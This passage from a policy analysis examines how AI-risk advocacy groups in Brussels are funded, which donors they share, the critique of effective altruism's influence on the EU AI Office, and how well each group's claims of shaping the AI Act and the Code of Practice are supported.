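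The budget figures cannot be meaningfully added together because they mix worldwide gifts to FLI, two organisations' yearly spending and Talos's plan for 2026. Staff figures can differ even for the same organisation. Companyweb's *Information about CFG* lists 10.9 full-time equivalent employees for the Centre for Future Generations in 2024, while the centre's annual report gives 35 for 2025. Both can be right, since the lower figure is from a year earlier and covers only the Belgian association.

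The three declared FTE figures measure the same thing, although on different dates. They total 6.35 posts, shared among thirteen people. LobbyFacts' *Fleishman-Hillard* (2025) lists 45 posts for one public-affairs consultancy, which had 85 lobbyists and 57 passes to the Parliament. The consultancy works for many clients, so it isn't a direct rival, but the comparison gives an idea of how small the AI-risk groups are by Brussels standards.

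### How funding affects stability and subject

FLI's Brussels office costs so little relative to the organisation's income that the team doesn't need to raise money in Europe or choose subjects that European donors like. This freedom let it work on general-purpose AI before the subject was fashionable. The main danger for the office is that FLI's leaders lose interest in the EU, and FLI's 2026 newsletters, which hardly mention it, are a bad sign. FLI's income is also less secure than its size suggests, since nearly all the donations it received in 2025 came from one donor.

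The Centre for Future Generations started with money from two foundations, and its annual report also thanks the co-founders for their generosity. This money let it open a headquarters and hire people to work on four technologies it considered under-served, without first finding a donor for each. After two years of deficits, fundraising has begun to affect what it works on. In 2025 the centre launched an "Incubator" for short, "fundable" projects, partly to approach particular donors. It also raised extra money for public campaigns on climate interventions. More donors would make the centre less dependent on any one of them, but some will want to fund only their favourite technology.

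The Future Society depends on grants. Its savings protect it against the sudden loss of a donor, but less well against the gradual pressure to work on what foundations want to fund. It turned to advanced AI just after its donations had jumped. However, its 2026 papers on search engines and Europe's technological dependence suggest that it still has some freedom to choose its topics.

SaferAI is funded by grants and by contracts, such as its review for Britain's AI Security Institute and its share of the AI Office tender. Contracts bring in money from institutions that may not share the donors' concerns. But they expire, and each pays for a defined task, which favours work on risks that SaferAI can model and measure over those it can only describe. Because the team is so small, a single grant or contract can determine whether it hires anyone in a given year.

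### Who funds whom

Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype, has documented ties to at least four of the groups. Digital Watch's *Future of Life Institute* lists him as a founder of FLI alongside Max Tegmark. He also funds grants for work on global catastrophic risks through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, including about $29 million for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The figures in the next table, for three of the groups and some of their partners, come from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

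| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | Of which conditional on other donations |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | $336,000 | None |
| SaferAI | $311,000 | $111,000 |
| GovAI | $756,000 | $696,000 |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $719,000 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | None |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | None |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | $200,000 |

The entries on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list are recommendations, and a few may never have become grants. FLI, the Centre for Future Generations, Pour Demain, CeSIA and Talos are not on the list, but the fund says it names most, not all, of the recipients. The fund expected to announce its 2026 main round that September.

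In 2025 twelve evaluators, in one panel of six and two of three, advised Tallinn by estimating how useful additional money would be to each applicant. Software combined their estimates with Tallinn's view of how much to rely on each evaluator, and he could adjust the amounts at the end. The Future Society's whole sum and nearly all of SaferAI's came from the same panel of three. Three people advising one donor is still a narrow basis for deciding who can afford to work on EU policy.

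The conditional sums are matching pledges, which pay out only when other donors give too. Nearly all of GovAI's money was pledged this way. To collect its full pledge, GovAI would have to raise $696,000 elsewhere if Tallinn matched other gifts one to one, or $232,000 if he gave three dollars for every outside dollar. The fund uses these pledges partly to make recipients less dependent on it, which will work less well if the other donors belong to the same circle.

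The shared donor matters most when several of these organisations agree in public. The Future Society and the Oxford initiative produced the memo on the "state of the art", whose authors included people from FLI and SaferAI. Tallinn helped found one of those four organisations, and his fund recommended money for the other three. His fund also recommended money for FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI, four of the six organisations that won the AI Office's contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

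Nothing suggests that Tallinn had a say in the memo or the bid, and the money was for general support, not for either project. But an official who counts the organisations behind a document could easily overestimate how many independent sources of money they have.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of Talos, which places fellows at FLI, the Centre for Future Generations, The Future Society, Pour Demain and SaferAI. Coefficient Giving thus indirectly provides these organisations with some extra staff.

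FLI funds other organisations as well as lobbying. It supplied nearly a fifth of The Future Society's 2023 budget and gives money to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, a news site that covers EU AI policy. In Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, FLI's Risto Uuk was one of the main voices asking for faster recruitment. The article disclosed FLI's donation where it introduced him. It also used budget figures from the Centre for Future Generations.

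The article also quoted an Irish MEP on the AI Office's uncompetitive salaries and a researcher at another think tank on the shortage of European specialists, so it wasn't an advertisement for FLI's position. The disclosure let readers judge Uuk's comments for themselves, but it doesn't help an official who receives the argument from FLI, reads it again in Transformer and mistakes the repetition for independent confirmation.

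### How rights groups are funded

Groups that work on discrimination, surveillance and other present harms also share a funder, the European AI & Society Fund. It has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to organisations in 27 countries, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. In its 2025 annual report, the fund counted 60 organisations and 14 fellows. More than half of the organisations work on social and environmental justice.

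That comes to between €2 million and €3 million a year for dozens of groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended roughly ten times as much in one round, but that money was for work worldwide, most of it unrelated to EU policy. The comparison also leaves out whatever the rights groups receive from other donors. These figures therefore don't show that AI-risk groups have ten times as much to spend in Brussels.

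The two funds differ more clearly in who decides on grants. Twenty funders have contributed to the European fund's grants since 2020, so no single donor's interests can dominate as easily as Tallinn's can in his own fund. But some of the European fund's money is also American, as its partners include the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the AI Collaborative, an initiative of The Omidyar Group. An objection to American philanthropy in EU policy as such would therefore apply to both funds.

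### The charge against the donors

Politico's 2022 article on FLI raised the group's ties to effective altruism. That objection has become more serious because AI-risk groups now help the regulator test models, and some of their trainees work there.

The objection is that funders could shape officials' priorities, even without conspiring or instructing anyone. Suppose a few wealthy people sincerely believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They pay for full-time specialists in Brussels, a fellowship that trains more of them, and journalism about the subject. The Commission is short of experts, so it hires or contracts the people who are available, many of whom learned in the same circle which risks matter most. After a few years, officials may regard loss of control as the serious subject and welfare algorithms as a matter for others, although no European voter was asked about these priorities.

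People already harmed by AI can rarely fund their own think tank. In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Vranken, of the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, recalled how biased algorithms had led to thousands of people being falsely accused of benefit fraud. In the Netherlands tens of thousands were accused, mostly from poor households or with a migrant background, and some were driven into debt and homelessness. Vranken was criticising technology companies, not AI-risk groups, but his example explains why rights groups resent attention to disasters that haven't happened.

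In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) extended the charge to the Commission. He wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's catastrophe-focused agenda "holds increasing sway". He saw effective altruism as competing with an AI ethics tradition based on human rights over which risks to put first.

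MLex is a subscription service, and the public opening of the article does not give the number of officials or define a link. A link could mean having worked at an organisation with effective altruist funding, or attending a reading group a few times. Bertuzzi wrote only that the agenda "could" influence how the office regulates companies.

Other sources support part of his claim. Talos and ML4Good, the training programme founded by CeSIA's director, both say that some of their former participants work at the AI Office, so it has some connections to this circle. Transformer named three recruits to the safety unit, one from Oxford and RAND, one from Google and one from Britain's AI Security Institute. Their beliefs can't be inferred from their former employers, and the Commission would look to places like these for people who understand frontier models, whatever it thought of effective altruism.

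### How well the defence holds up

Defenders of the groups can point out that the AI Act itself names systemic risk. Three of the Code's four working groups dealt with it, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An official who asks a company about biological weapons is therefore doing the job that Parliament and the Council created.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that officials invented the task, but it is partly circular, because FLI and The Future Society had lobbied for such rules. The legal definition also covers far more than catastrophes, so officials still have to decide how much weight to give each risk.

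In the AI Office tender, the lots on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, on cyber offence and on loss of control make up €5.6 million of €9.08 million, or 62%. That fits Bertuzzi's description, but it doesn't show that effective altruism was the reason, especially since cyber offence is the largest of the three lots and governments worried about cyberattacks long before these groups arrived. The office's first formal requests for information fit his description less well, because one set was about summaries of training data, a matter of copyright and transparency.

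The organisations' donors are only partly public. FLI and The Future Society have named their main donors, but not always the people behind the money. The Centre for Future Generations promises to publish a list of funders but gives no amounts in its annual report, and SaferAI withholds its full list.

Donors sometimes disclose more than recipients. Anyone can look up how much Tallinn's fund recommended for SaferAI, and how much of that depended on other gifts. Critics can therefore trace a good deal of funding through grant databases, but they can't tell how much is missing.

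The third defence is that industry has far more access, and the figures support this. Vranken found that 86% of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, as were 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI. The imbalance extends beyond AI. Kergueno found NGOs in only 16% of the Commission meetings logged between December 2024 and April 2026. Corporate interests accounted for 84 of the 100 organisations with the most access.

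These numbers make it hard to believe that a dozen or so lobbyists control EU policy on AI. But rights groups also complain about which NGOs get the remaining meeting time, and none of the figures separates rights groups from AI-risk groups. Meeting counts also leave out contractors who set test thresholds and former fellows who now work as officials.

Despite their dispute, AI-risk groups and rights groups were on the same side of the biggest argument about foundation models, at least in 2023, and much of the industry opposed them. Vranken and the Parliament both wanted developers to be required to check training data for bias, reduce risks to fundamental rights and limit the models' environmental damage. FLI wanted such duties too, although partly for different reasons.

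The complaint about concentrated funding has the strongest evidence. The AI Office has links to effective altruism, but nobody has published a reliable count of them. The evidence that donors have diverted officials' attention from present harms is weaker, because the legislators themselves asked for rules on large-scale risks and governments had their own reasons to want them.

Grant databases don't show whether those risks are "speculative". If frontier models could soon help someone make a pathogen, the donors are paying for scarce expertise that governments neglected. Otherwise, they are paying able people to distract the regulator. Knowing who funded an argument is a reason to check it more carefully, but the funding doesn't make it false.

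### What would count as influence

A group has influenced a text if the text would have been different without it. Nobody can rerun a negotiation with FLI absent, so the best one can do is ask how likely the available evidence would be if FLI had done nothing.

A request has to come before a change to have influenced it. This is only a minimum, because in a long negotiation somebody has already asked for almost everything. Matching wording is stronger evidence if the phrase is long and unusual, is missing from the previous draft and has no common source.

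Testimony from the people who negotiated or drafted the text is usually still better evidence of influence, since they know which arguments changed their minds. They may flatter a friendly group, so testimony from an official who disagreed with the group is most useful. If a stronger actor, such as the Parliament or a large government, wanted the same change, it would probably have happened anyway.

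The table ranks the groups' claims by this standard, from best to worst supported.

| Claim or proposal | Request came first? | Matching wording? | Testimony from negotiators? | Did stronger actors want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI helped shape the rules on general-purpose AI | Yes | Partly, but some came from an earlier Council text | General praise only | Not clearly in early 2022; the Parliament did by 2023 |
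| The Future Society proposed tiers based on computing power | Yes | Similar structure | None found | Negotiators were already considering tiers |
| SaferAI's framework fed into the Code | Yes, by five months | Similar steps | None found | The drafters had their own risk experts |
| Pour Demain shaped parts of the Code and helped get the AI Office more staff | Plausible, dates unclear | Not shown | None found | Yes, at least on staff |
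| CeSIA's recommendations entered the Code "verbatim" | Not shown | Claimed, but not quoted | None found | Unclear |
| The Centre for Future Generations helped put a CERN for AI on the agenda | No | Not relevant | None found | Yes, the Commission President |

The French text of May 2022 is the best evidence of FLI's influence, even without testimony from the French officials, but the success didn't last. According to Vranken, the French start-up Mistral opened a Brussels lobbying office in 2023 under Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, who played a key role in turning the French government against rules for foundation models.

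The final Act still covered these models, but by then FLI was one member of a large coalition that included the Parliament. FLI's most demanding request, the notified body, failed, roughly as one would expect if its influence depended on having allies.

The Future Society ranks second because it made a specific proposal shortly before the deal and had calls with Commission staff in the same weeks. SaferAI follows closely because its framework shares more steps with the final text, but it ranks lower because those steps have more obvious sources elsewhere.

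Pour Demain's claim about the AI Office's staff illustrates why stronger actors matter. In 2025 Transformer reported that the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year. The MEP Axel Voss had already argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200.

CeSIA's place in the table is provisional. It would move to the top, ahead of FLI, if it published its submissions and they confirmed the word-for-word claim. The Centre for Future Generations ranks last. It could make a better case for a narrower claim, such as that officials used its budget or legal analysis, if an official confirmed this.

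This standard works poorly for influence that leaves no public text. SaferAI's standards expert leads a drafting project, and several groups help the AI Office decide when a model counts as dangerous. These roles could matter more than any claim in the table. Measuring their effect would require comparing the thresholds that contractors propose with those the AI Office adopts, and seeing which changes its officials made.
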